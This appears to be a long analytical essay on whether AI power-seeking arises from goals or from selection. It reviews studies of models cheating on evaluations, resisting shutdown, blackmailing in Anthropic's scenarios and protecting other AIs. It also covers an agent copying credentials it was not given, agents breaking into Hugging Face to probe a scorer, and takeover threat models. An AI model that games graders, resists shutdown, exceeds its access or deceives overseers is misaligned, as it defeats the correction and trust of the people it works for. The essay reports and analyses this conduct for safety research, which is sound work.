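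METR normally counts attempts in which the model cheated as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was this wide because METR then had no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement, and it warns that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

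More than one kind of motive could explain the cheating. An agent with a mixture of narrower motives might have learned to look for hidden tests because that often worked. A reward-seeker would look for them because it wanted a high score. Redwood Research notes that a schemer might also cheat if training would otherwise replace it with something that scored better. The model cheated openly, which makes a skilled schemer less likely, though perhaps not a clumsy one. Habit alone is a weaker explanation for one of the incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

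OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) attributes the model's misbehaviour in coding work mainly to overeagerness and to reading instructions as allowing anything not clearly forbidden. In one case inside the company, a user had asked the model only to keep a job going. The job could not read its files, so the model searched for hidden login credentials and copied them to another machine to get the job running. OpenAI saw no action that it judged to be part of a broader misaligned plan. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the rate of serious misbehaviour at about one in 400 of OpenAI's simulated coding tasks.

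The credentials gave the model access that nobody had authorised, so it gained a little power as a means to an ordinary task. This is some evidence against another of Heylighen's arguments, that machines will not converge on the same means because no computer could evaluate all the outcomes of an action in the real world. An agent doesn't need to evaluate all of them to notice that a password would help it finish a job.

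Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested more directly whether training makes a model follow whatever earns reward. They took two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader, the system that scores its work, rewards a compact way of writing loops in computer code, while another authority, such as the developer, prefers the ordinary way. For the other copy they reversed the two preferences. They then measured

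grader gap = rate of compact loops when the grader prefers them − rate when the other authority prefers them.

If the first copy uses compact loops in 80 per cent of cases and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of about zero, and one that followed the other authority would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied this test to successive versions of a model from one of OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs, before any safety training. The gap tended to grow in later versions, while the gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed small. In one scenario, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool. Whether a late version kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, much more than it did for an early version.

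This is the best evidence here that selection can produce something like a goal. Training on reward made the model responsive to its beliefs about reward, including new ones it had acquired from invented documents. A fixed habit of writing compact loops would not respond to beliefs in that way. But Højmark and colleagues say their measure doesn't separate a model that wants the grader's approval for itself from one that wants it for some later purpose, so the result doesn't show whether the model was becoming a fitness-seeker or a schemer. They also warn against inferring the motive from cheating alone, because a model can cheat out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests.

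By May 2026, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* judged that misalignment in current systems increasingly resembled fitness-seeking, though it remained somewhat incoherent. The paper considered fitness-seekers safer than schemers in many ways, but still a serious concern.

### Goals that change after training

In 2026 Mallen clarified that the behavioral selection model leaves out reflection, which might turn out to be the main cause of AI motives. An agent that thinks about its goals, or discusses them with other agents, may change them without further training. Much of what people want comes from their culture rather than from selection among their distant ancestors. Mallen expected something similar of AI systems once they could stay coherent over long periods, which he thought they could not yet do well.

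Redwood Research gives two reasons why fitness-seeking might not survive reflection. First, an agent that wants reward on the current task has no reason from that desire to care what it will want tomorrow. A long-term goal does give it a reason, so even a weak one might gradually come to dominate. Second, "reward" is a poor guide in unfamiliar situations, and it is unclear what an agent that wanted it would do after gaining complete control of the reward process. A system might therefore leave training as a fitness-seeker with a weak long-term goal and end up close to a schemer. This is speculation about agents nobody has yet observed, but it limits how much one can infer from a correct account of training.

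In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks instead expects competition to push AI systems' goals toward fitness itself. He imagines systems that can edit their values by rewriting their own code. Some come to value fitness directly. Systems that still value other things spend effort on those things and lose ground, until the most influential systems all have fitness as their main goal. Hendrycks calls this fitness convergence.

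Suppose two lines of AI systems earn the same income per system. The first spends all of it on making copies of itself, while the second spends 95 per cent on copies and the rest on protecting rainforests. If growth is proportional to spending on copies, the second line shrinks by 5 per cent relative to the first in every round. If the two lines start with equal numbers, after 90 rounds there is about one system that protects rainforests for every hundred that don't.

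But this selects against spending on rainforests, not against caring about them. A patient system could put all its resources into copying itself for now and intend to protect the forests once it had no rivals. It would grow as fast as a system that valued only fitness, so competition could not favor one over the other, just as training could not favor a fitness-seeker over a schemer. Fitness convergence therefore predicts that competitive systems will act as if they valued fitness, but its further claim that all their other values must disappear is too strong, because long-term values can survive in systems that are willing to wait.

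It is also unclear why a system would make the first edit. Bostrom's argument about keeping the same goals implies that a system that values rainforests has a reason to leave its values alone. The first systems to value fitness directly might come from errors, or from people experimenting out of curiosity. They could then spread even if no other system chose to join them, but they would need something close to ecosystem selection, because a breeder could refuse to copy them.

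### Acting to survive selection

An agent that understands how others select it can try to improve its chances of being selected, like the moths with human intelligence that Schmookler imagines. Its goals, which selection had determined, then help to determine its fitness.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* gives the example of Volkswagen, which installed software that made its engines run cleaner during emissions tests than on the road. Regulators meant to select for clean engines but selected for engines that were clean in a test. Selection can fail in the same way to remove a general disposition, such as aggression. Human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because many aggressive people restrain themselves when they expect punishment. If they restrain themselves well enough, their aggressive disposition has no effect on fitness,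 so selection doesn't remove it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* suggests that selection could fail in the same way against AI systems that are selfish only when nobody will notice.

Influence-seekers are the clearest case, and resemble the influence-seeking patterns that the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned about earlier. Redwood Research describes an "honest test" that could reveal a reward-seeker, in which developers give a model real control over its training inside a sealed computer system and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A reward-seeker that trusted the offer would do so, even if it knew the developers would then withdraw it from use. An influence-seeker would decline to, because it wants to remain in use.

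Developers who keep removing the models that fail such tests may therefore unintentionally favour influence-seekers or schemers. They could stop and look for the cause, but a company racing its competitors may be reluctant to accept the delay. Its alternatives are to release a visibly misaligned model or to train against the warning signs until they disappear.

An influence-seeker might behave well for a long time, but its good behaviour depends on other people being able to withdraw it if it misbehaves. If it could take that ability away, it would have a reason to do so, because an agent with complete power no longer needs anyone to select it. Selection would then have produced an agent that wants power in order to end its own selection.

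Such an agent would have to understand how people evaluate it, and GPT-5.6 Sol shows signs of this. METR saw the model reason about the evaluation environment. OpenAI looked for "metagaming", reasoning about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor the model. It found more metagaming than in the previous model, GPT-5.5, on a set of evaluation tasks, but almost none in simulations of ordinary use. Transformer reports that another evaluator, Apollo Research, found the model less likely than GPT-5.5 to say that it was being tested. The model may have noticed less often, or noticed without saying so.

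A model can understand selection without wanting to survive it. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model could reason about its overseers and then ignore what the grader prefers because it cares more about something else.

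## How can the two explanations be told apart?

An agent's good behaviour under selection is poor evidence of what it wants, because agents with very different motives can earn the same reward. Watching the agent for longer adds little evidence. Changing something is more useful, because the two explanations then predict different results.

| Test | If the members' goals drive the growth of power | If selection among members drives it |
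|---|---|---|
| Stop the copying and the closures | Power keeps growing | Average power stops growing |
| Change the circumstances | Behaviour adjusts at once, or even in advance | Behaviour adjusts over several rounds |
| Block the usual route to power | Members look for another route | Growth stalls until a variant with another route spreads |
| Follow the same members over time | The members themselves change | Only the mix of members changes |
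| Look for records or internal states | Something represents the goal, and existed before the growth | Nothing needs to represent it |
| Rerun history from the same start | Members with the goal gain power again, perhaps by new routes | The same traits win again |

In the bakery town, the council could suspend selection for ten years by rescuing every failing bakery and licensing no new ones. If the average bakery still grew more powerful, closures and new openings could not be the reason. The reason might be the owners' ambitions, but it might also be a new railway, so this test can rule out selection but can't show that a goal is responsible. The equivalent test for an AI model is to stop training it. Once developers freeze the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, reward no longer strengthens or weakens anything inside it. If the model then gains power in the course of its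 work, the cause is something it already contained, although earlier selection may have put it there.

The timing of a change can be more informative. Suppose the council announces in March that it will tax large bakeries from January. An owner who wants to keep her money may sell some shops in the summer. Selection cannot act on a loss that nobody has suffered yet, so if bakers acted out of habit, large bakeries would become rarer only after the tax had started to put them out of business. But habits can be conditional. Bakers whose grandparents lived through several taxes might have inherited the rule "sell when a tax is coming". The test therefore works best with a kind of change that none of the bakers' predecessors faced.

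Blocking a route has a similar weakness as a test. If the bank stops lending, an ambitious owner may look for a partner, but an owner with ten habits may also try them one after another. The two can be told apart by whether their first attempts suit the new obstacle.

Tracking individual members over time distinguishes cases that have the same overall percentages. Suppose 40 of 100 bakeries reinvest their profits at the start, and 80 per cent do at the end. Fifty of the other bakeries may have closed, leaving 40 reinvesting bakeries out of 50, or none may have closed and 40 owners may have started reinvesting. If the owners changed their practice, their reasons still matter, because an owner who merely copies a successful neighbour helps to spread the practice by selection.

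Letters, minutes or an AI system's written reasoning may contain an explicit statement of a goal. Records from before the power grew are the best evidence, because people invent respectable motives afterwards. The lack of a record is only weak evidence that there was no goal. Few shop owners, for example, write down why they opened their shops.

Rerunning events mainly tests whether an outcome was luck. Suppose ten towns start out alike, and chance alone decides, with even odds, whether reinvesting or not reinvesting takes over in each. The probability that reinvesting wins in all ten is 1 in 1,024, so ten wins would be strong evidence against luck. They would not favour selection over goals, because reinvesting might also win every time if ambitious owners were behind it. Historians cannot rerun European history, but AI researchers can put the same model in the same situation a thousand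 times. To find out whether the model got its motives by luck, they would have to rerun its training, which costs far more.

### Why do models resist shutdown?

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in 2025 that some models sabotaged a mechanism for switching them off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes a fuller version of the experiment, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the model received a notice that asking for the next problem would run a script to switch it off. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

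When a user prompt told the models to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. When the instruction said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction, Grok 4 resisted 2 per cent of the time. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* instead reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93 to 97 per cent under stricter prompting. The position of the instruction may explain the difference. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), Palisade's models resisted more when the order to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is odd if the models were weighing survival against authority, because the system prompt normally has more authority than the user's message.

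Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined a similar set-up, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used a stricter measure, counting a model as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, and ran each version about 1,000 times.

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and it must comply | 84% |
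| Compliance comes before every other instruction, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it after its deletion | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

No training took place between versions, so selection cannot explain why the same model behaved so differently. Selection may still explain why the model responds to instructions at all. The last row is the most useful for identifying the motive. A model that valued its survival for its own sake would have as much reason to resist after handing in its answers as before, while a model that wanted to finish the task would have no reason to resist once it had handed them in. Zero failures in 1,000 runs makes a true failure rate above about 0.3 per cent unlikely, though it doesn't prove that failure is impossible.

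Gemini's reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle in a third of the runs where it failed to comply without a warning, and in 89 per cent of those where it failed to comply after one. Resistance by a model that treats the notice as part of a puzzle is weak evidence of what it would do under a real threat.

A commenter objected that Google DeepMind had attributed too much of the model's behavior to ambiguity. In his view, the model reasoned that shutdown would interfere with its task, which is exactly the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, but gave priority to explicit instructions. One of the researchers replied that such reasoning about a single task does not show a general tendency toward self-preservation. They agree about what happened in the experiment but disagree about what a model would do when nobody has thought to write the relevant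 instruction. Both seem right, the commenter that reasoning about how to complete one assigned task can still be instrumental, and the researcher that the experiment can't show how widely a model would reason this way.

BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication, ended by asking whether resistance could return even when the instructions were clear. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) come closest to answering this in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted shutdown requests into recordings of real and simulated programming work, and gave each model a way to verify that a request came from its operator. They tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2 (a set of command-line tasks), and 1.4 per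 cent on recorded conversations with developers. The highest rate was 11.7 per cent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench. No model complied every time, and some refused even after verifying the request.

Unfinished work seems to account for part of the resistance. In all three settings, models resisted least when told that their task had been cancelled, as one would expect if they had been resisting in order to finish it. On SWE-bench, resistance rose from 0.3 per cent early in the recordings to 1.2 per cent late, where more replies mentioned that the work was nearly done. But the cancellation notice didn't say that the model would be switched off, so a model resisting in order to survive would also have had less reason to resist.

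Suspicion was the most common stated reason on Terminal-Bench, given in 39 per cent of refusals. Qwen's resistance there fell from 21.6 per cent at the start of the recordings to 2.9 per cent at the end, largely because it voiced fewer suspicions. Claude Fable 5 never resisted on Terminal-Bench when it had the verification tool, but it resisted in 23 per cent of tests in separate runs without the tool. A model that ignores an order of unknown origin is not necessarily protecting itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed genuine requests, also stopped for 26 of 32 fake ones. Biyani and colleagues caution that stated reasons do not establish motives, and in about half the refusals on SWE-bench the model gave no reason.

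*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) takes the differences between companies' models in Palisade's experiment as a sign that particular training choices produce resistance. That would make selection during training part of the explanation. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the models also differ in ability and in how they interpret ambiguous instructions. A better test would change one training choice and keep everything else the same.

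### Blackmail and borrowed stories

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put models in more dramatic situations. According to *I must delete the evidence* (2026), each model received a fictional scenario and the emails of an invented company, then faced either a conflict with the company's goals or possible replacement by another model. In the best-known version, the emails revealed that the person about to replace the model was having an affair, which the model could threaten to expose. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, notes that Anthropic tested 16 models and found the problem in other developers' models as well as its own. In a scenario that Anthropic called highly improbable, models often failed to report an emergency that threatened an executive's life.

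*AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* acknowledges that the threat of replacement alone sometimes led to blackmail, and that explicit safety warnings did not end it. This behaviour is harder to attribute to an unfinished task than the results of the maths experiment. But the scenarios gave the models both a threat and an easy means of blackmail, which may have suggested that blackmail was the expected next step.

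The objection that Boudry shares with the AI safety researcher Séb Krier applies here: a model continues the story it is given, just as it declares its undying love when the story is a romance. *Why did my model do that?* reports a case that partly supports this. It traced one instance of deception by the model DeepSeek R1 to a goal of staying consistent with a past that the experimenters had constructed for it.

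One reply is that a story can give an AI agent a goal. While the agent plays a blackmailer, the character's aims may predict what it will do, including how it gets around an obstacle. The agent may also have a working email account, so it could do harm that a novelist writing a blackmailer's letter does not. The objection that the agent is only playing a part is stronger if one wants to know what the model would do in other settings, because a character's goal should disappear when the story changes.

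Researchers can test this with a less dramatic scenario in which the model still benefits from resisting. If models resist only when the plot suggests a rebellion, the objection holds. The programming recordings are much less dramatic than a story about adultery, and some models still refused verified requests to stop, though rarely. Researchers can also keep the dramatic plot but change the scenario so that resisting no longer helps the model. If the model still resorted to blackmail when this could not prevent its replacement, it would be following the plot rather than pursuing its survival.

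Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports another experiment, by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, in which the models had nothing to gain for themselves. Gemini 3 Flash disabled another AI's shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when the two had a history of good relations. A Google DeepMind team had found that sabotage for self-preservation almost vanished when prompts did not stress the importance of completing a task, but the prompts in this experiment did not stress it either. Neither a wish to survive nor an unfinished task explains this result well. A learned habit of cooperation might explain it, and so might imitation of stories about loyal friends.

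Later models may no longer act harmfully in the published scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage on four models and found no harmful action in 48 runs, though some replies to the blackmail scenario broke off before the model had finished deliberating. The paper suggests that companies now train models to refuse these well-known scenarios. If so, companies changed the mix of models by replacing those that blackmailed with those that didn't. Boudry would call this domestication. He argues that a Darwinian account of deception needs deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations, and here selection favored the models that didn't blackmail.

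However, the replication ran each model only six times on each scenario, and a model that resorts to blackmail in a fifth of runs would still show none in six runs about a quarter of the time. If companies did train their models on these plots, avoiding blackmail in them is also weak evidence of how a model would behave in a new one.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test. No one had given them a story about rebellion. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can use a specified flaw to break into a program. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible to solve in the required way. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about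 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's scorer worked. An AI system classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
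|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Their interest in infrastructure and credentials fits the pattern of seeking power as a means to an end. So does the behavior of one leading agent. It hoped Hugging Face's systems would turn out to be connected to its own task, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. But its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

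An agent's mistakes are the best evidence of its goals. The agents had already worked out answers that would have earned full marks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had found those answers. They spent days trying to deceive it, although OpenAI's version made no such check. An explanation by goals accounts for this easily because it refers to what an agent believes rather than to what is true. Højmark and colleagues had to use invented documents to give models false beliefs about a grader, whereas these agents formed their false belief by reading the ExploitGym paper.

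The speed of the spread also counts against selection among agents. On 11 July, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent within hours. New agents kept arriving and could have changed the mix, but METR also looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90 per cent of those quickly joined too. Existing agents had changed their behaviour, many of them switching from other projects once somebody had shown that the attack could work.

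Some of this was imitation. One agent acknowledged that the attack went beyond its task but reasoned, "peers doing it. We should continue." Practices on the board could also spread by selection. One agent set up a personal mailbox that nobody used. Hours later another agent independently had the same idea, and this time other agents copied it. Selection can therefore act on practices while each agent pursues a goal.

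OpenAI had also, in effect, blocked a route. On 6 July it replaced the system where earlier agents had left messages, erasing their board. By 8 July new agents had created at least two more boards, and the founder of the main one didn't know about the other. The practice therefore didn't depend on surviving messages. Each group may have worked out afresh that other agents might help. But OpenAI's researchers told METR that models had been improvising such boards since at least May, so the model may instead have learned the habit.

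The agents' ultimate goals are less clear. Many could not say how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something useful. Some took risks that would probably make them fail their own tasks so that they could get information for the others. Wanting a high score for themselves doesn't explain this well, though several of these agents believed they had little left to lose. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, from Apollo Research, judges that present models probably try to please a grader without any further motive. The agents' interest in the scorer is consistent with that, but also with having another goal that a high score would help them achieve.

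The seven hundred agents also can't be counted as independent pieces of evidence, because about 95 per cent of those involved were copies of one internal research model and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Their shared behaviour reveals much about those two models but little about AI systems in general. Luck also played a part, because the attack grew out of one agent finding working credentials. The board had formed more than once, but nobody has rerun the episode to see whether an attack would follow again.

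METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records and did not have time to check the classification of motives closely. The investigators found the system's work hard to check, and they inspected only a few passages by hand, mostly ones it had picked out. They could not rule out that the system had misled them.

The investigation did not cover how training produced this behaviour. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. Training might also have rewarded earlier agents for cheating, or taught a general persistence that led to cheating when the task was impossible. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators could search the training data to see how often similar incidents occurred, then remove particular parts of it and train again. If a model trained without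 the episodes in which cheating was rewarded showed no interest in scorers, selection by those rewards would explain the interest. If the interest remained, investigators would need another explanation.

### Is a goal only a useful description?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we take the "intentional stance" towards a system when we predict its behaviour by asking what a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires would do. We predict a chess computer's moves better by assuming that it wants to win than by tracing its circuits. Dennett thought that a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way really has beliefs and desires, and that having them requires no further internal feature.

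If any stable pattern counts as a goal, no test could show that a goal was missing. One can say that a thermostat wants the room to be warm, or, as Friedman did, that surviving firms behave as if they were maximising returns. With goals defined this broadly, explanation by goals and explanation by selection might seem to be just two ways of talking.

The tests above don't need an inner ingredient either. They check whether the description by goals still predicts correctly after an unfamiliar change. A thermostat with a broken heater won't shut the window or light a fire, so its "desire" for warmth predicts nothing beyond its one mechanism. An owner who sells shops in the summer is preparing for a tax before it has closed any firms, which firms that merely behave as if they wanted profit will not do. Dennett's account therefore allows the distinction, since the intentional stance can succeed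 for each owner, or only for the population that remains after selection.

*Stated values, revealed habits* favors describing an AI system by its habits, because the words "preferences" and "values" can mislead. This caution is sensible for the shutdown tests, where the same model may comply in one setting and refuse in another. It suits the Hugging Face agents less well, because they tried one approach after another to satisfy a check they only believed existed. A list of habits long enough to cover all those attempts would predict less than the single assumption that they wanted a passing score.

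### When only behaviour is visible

Outside researchers usually cannot inspect a company's training data or a model's internal workings, and sometimes cannot see the model's reasoning. They can still change the model's circumstances, block one way of reaching an outcome, and repeat a situation many times. If the company identifies its versions, they can also check whether behaviour changed within one version or because a new version replaced the old one. Freezing a model requires the company's cooperation, unless the weights are public.

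*Why did my model do that?* used only such outside methods, and found that changing one feature of a situation was by far the most effective way to check a suspected motive. But it is hard to know exactly what a change has altered. For example, telling a model that its task is cancelled removes the reason to finish, but may also make the order sound more official. An experimenter can be more confident if several unrelated methods point to the same motive. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* adds that conflicting instructions can produce behaviour that only looks purposeful, as they seem to have done in the maths experiment.

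A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Biyani and colleagues found that building their tests from real developers' conversations made them harder for AI judges to identify as tests, which suggests one way to reduce the problem. But this method would not expose an agent that is waiting for the right moment to act. A bakery owner who plans to buy out her rivals when the old mill owner dies may run an ordinary shop for twenty years, adjusting to taxes and loan refusals just as an owner without that plan would. Her behaviour would not reveal the plan until the mill owner died or somebody convinced her that he had.

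## Which AI risk arguments need an agent that wants power?

A person can hide a plan for twenty years, and an AI system might do the same, so it may be a long time before anyone knows whether a particular system wants power. Meanwhile, we can test how much the best-known arguments that AI could lead to catastrophe depend on the answer, by removing from each the premise that any AI system wants power, whether for its own sake or as a means, and seeing how much of the argument still holds.

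The test removes the desire for power only from AI systems. People may still want power, and an AI system may still plan its work, as long as it never chooses an action because it would gain power by it. An argument can pass this test and still be wrong for other reasons. If it fails, its conclusion may still be true but would need other support.

### Carlsmith's two arguments

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the argument from power-seeking step by step. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at some task that brings power, such as hacking or military strategy, and that plan using a model of the world good enough to predict what would happen if they gained or lost power over people. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, falls short of this, and so do chess programs. The agents that broke into Hugging Face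 came closer.

The argument has six steps, all of which would happen by 2070. First, it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems. Second, people have strong incentives to build them. Third, systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still seem good enough to use. Fourth, some of these flawed systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage. Fifth, their power grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost control. Sixth, this loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential. In 2021 Carlsmith put the probability of all six steps at about 5 per cent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 per cent.

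If no system wants power, the first two steps of the argument are unaffected, but the chance that a deployed system seeks power is zero. The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so it is also zero.

Carlsmith chose to rest the argument on this step. He imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. People in the other town may die, but the flaw doesn't threaten humanity's future. The system would be far more dangerous if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted engineers' attempts to remove it. A system that doesn't seek power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't fight to keep that power. Carlsmith therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem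 in time. The same objection applies to every argument that still works without assuming an agent that wants power.

Carlsmith accepts that the deleted premise could be false. Developers will penalise any power-seeking they see, so training might produce a grid controller that plans cleverly for the favoured town but never considers plans that would increase its own power. He suspects this would be hard, because the system would have to understand how power would serve its objective and still pass over every plan that used it.

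In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether an AI system could get through training by pretending. He considers a planner somewhat more capable than a human that understands its situation and was trained with the standard methods of the time. He estimates a chance of about 25 per cent that such a model would perform well in substantial part to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. His main reason is that performing well may be a good way to gain power. If so, a very wide range of goals would lead a model to perform well, whereas the goals that produce equally good performance without scheming are much more specific.

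This argument also fails, because a schemer by definition seeks power. A smaller claim still holds: careless human feedback rewards systems for looking well behaved, so many of them will look better than they are. That would make tests less reliable, but unreliable tests don't lead to a takeover if the system being tested doesn't want power.

Selection matters to the argument about scheming because training would have to favor a schemer, but training may instead select against schemers. A schemer spends effort on its long-term plan and on looking for chances to escape, which may lower its performance. Before a model understands that it is in training, it also loses reward whenever it neglects its current task to pursue a long-term goal. Carlsmith warns that counting possible goals can be misleading if we ignore how strongly training selects among them. He also thinks developers could strengthen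 the selection against schemers, for example by giving models less time to think.

### Christiano's two failures

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) has two parts, and the test gives a different result for each. Part I is about what people can measure. People can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because they can count the votes, but they can't learn that way how to help Bob decide whether he should vote for her, because nobody can score that soon enough. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between these two kinds of task. For instance, companies would increase their profits by manipulating customers, and the police would reduce complaints by suppressing them.

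Suppose a police force uses software that tries out procedures and keeps whichever leads to the fewest complaints. Better patrols reduce complaints from 100 a month to 90, while a longer complaint form reduces them to 60. The software keeps the form and tries variations on it. Victims of crime have lost influence over the police, although the software doesn't seek power and the chief wants less crime.

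In Part I, Christiano expects people to correct bad measures for a while, until large-scale corrections meet opposition from "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". If AI systems foresee a reform and act to prevent it, they want to keep power as a means, and deleting that desire from the argument removes this step. But reforms can also fail because people judge them by the same bad measures. For example, if people judge a reform by the number of complaints, a shorter complaint form would look like a mistake because it would raise that number. This version of the step needs selection but not a desire for power, though it assumes that people can no longer tell that the measure is wrong.

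Without an agent that wants power, Part I supports a lasting loss of control over society's direction, but not extinction. In the online discussion, Christiano said he didn't think robot armies were a short-term concern in Part I's scenario. Developers can probably train systems to produce results that look acceptable on video, but the videos would still look fine after people had lost control of where society was going. He thought an AI killing everyone was a worry only if training had given it aims other than the ones its developers specified.

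The researcher Carl Shulman replied that this condition would be unstable. He argued that people would either use fairly well aligned AI systems to undo the manipulation or, if they had lost the power to undo it, go on to lose nearly everything. The first possibility is a real problem for Part I, because the software that lengthened the complaint form could also survey crime victims, and a chief who asked for such a survey would find out what had happened.

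Part II begins with selection. Patterns that expand their own influence, such as organisms, corrupt officials and companies obsessed with growth, come to dominate unless something suppresses them. Training searches through a vast number of policies, or ways of behaving. A policy that sought influence would score well, because scoring well is a good way to obtain influence. If systems that seem nice were given more responsibility, seeming nice would become the best strategy for such a policy. Shulman compared this to how living things adapted to survive and expand, and Christiano agreed.

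About half of Part II still holds if no system wants power. Patterns of behavior can spread without a goal behind them, as the habit of leaving mistakes out of reports did in the earlier example, and institutions can come to depend on them. A war or a cyberattack could then make many automated systems fail together. But in Christiano's ending, the influence-seekers behave well until society could no longer recover from such a failure, then stop because they now have more to gain from the aftermath. A system can only time the change this way if it foresees what it could gain. Without that foresight, the collapse is a very large accident and the survivors can rebuild unopposed, whereas in Christiano's version they face capable systems that they probably cannot get rid of.

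### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch looks for causes of catastrophe outside any single agent. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. The group still arrives, though different people may lead at different times.

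His main example, the production web, begins with software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do most of their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all companies adopt it. The most automated companies can make deals fastest, and they begin to trade mainly with one another in materials, property, construction and power. Together with robotic factories that can build almost anything, they eventually need nothing from companies outside the web.

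One of these companies then develops software that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years machines have replaced the human staff, who leave with generous payments. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow for them, and regulators lose the records they relied on. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so it is hard to persuade a court that consumers were harmed. By the time people agree that the companies endanger human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut down the well-defended facilities. The companies keep using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need, until people die out.

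Critch retells the story with different details. In one version the software replaces engineers before managers, which is closer to events so far, since AI companies sold coding agents well before they sold anything that could run a business. In another, the banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and the stricter countries give way. The ending is the same each time because competition makes up for any one participant's restraint, as when a company slows down and its rivals take its customers.

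The slow versions do not need an agent that wants power. Companies adopt the software because it makes money, and the ones that refuse shrink. In the version with automated banks, a government could shut the companies down only by fighting a civil war against them and the people who rely on them to survive. This explains why the companies are hard to shut down without assuming a system that wants to hold on to power. Their well-defended facilities are a weaker explanation, because fences and alarms would not stop an army.

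A faster version, in which automated organisations take over the economy within about two years, does need agents that want power. Some of these organisations leak news to weaken companies' bargaining positions. Homeowners receive cars and yachts to deter them from opposing the new economy, and armed drones visit heads of state. These are plans to gain and keep power. Critch wants readers to pay less attention to speed than to the underlying process, but speed affects whether the argument needs such an agent. Over decades, companies can find profitable practices by accident and others can copy them. Two years leaves much less time for that, so some agent probably has to plan the moves in advance, unless machines can run trials very quickly.

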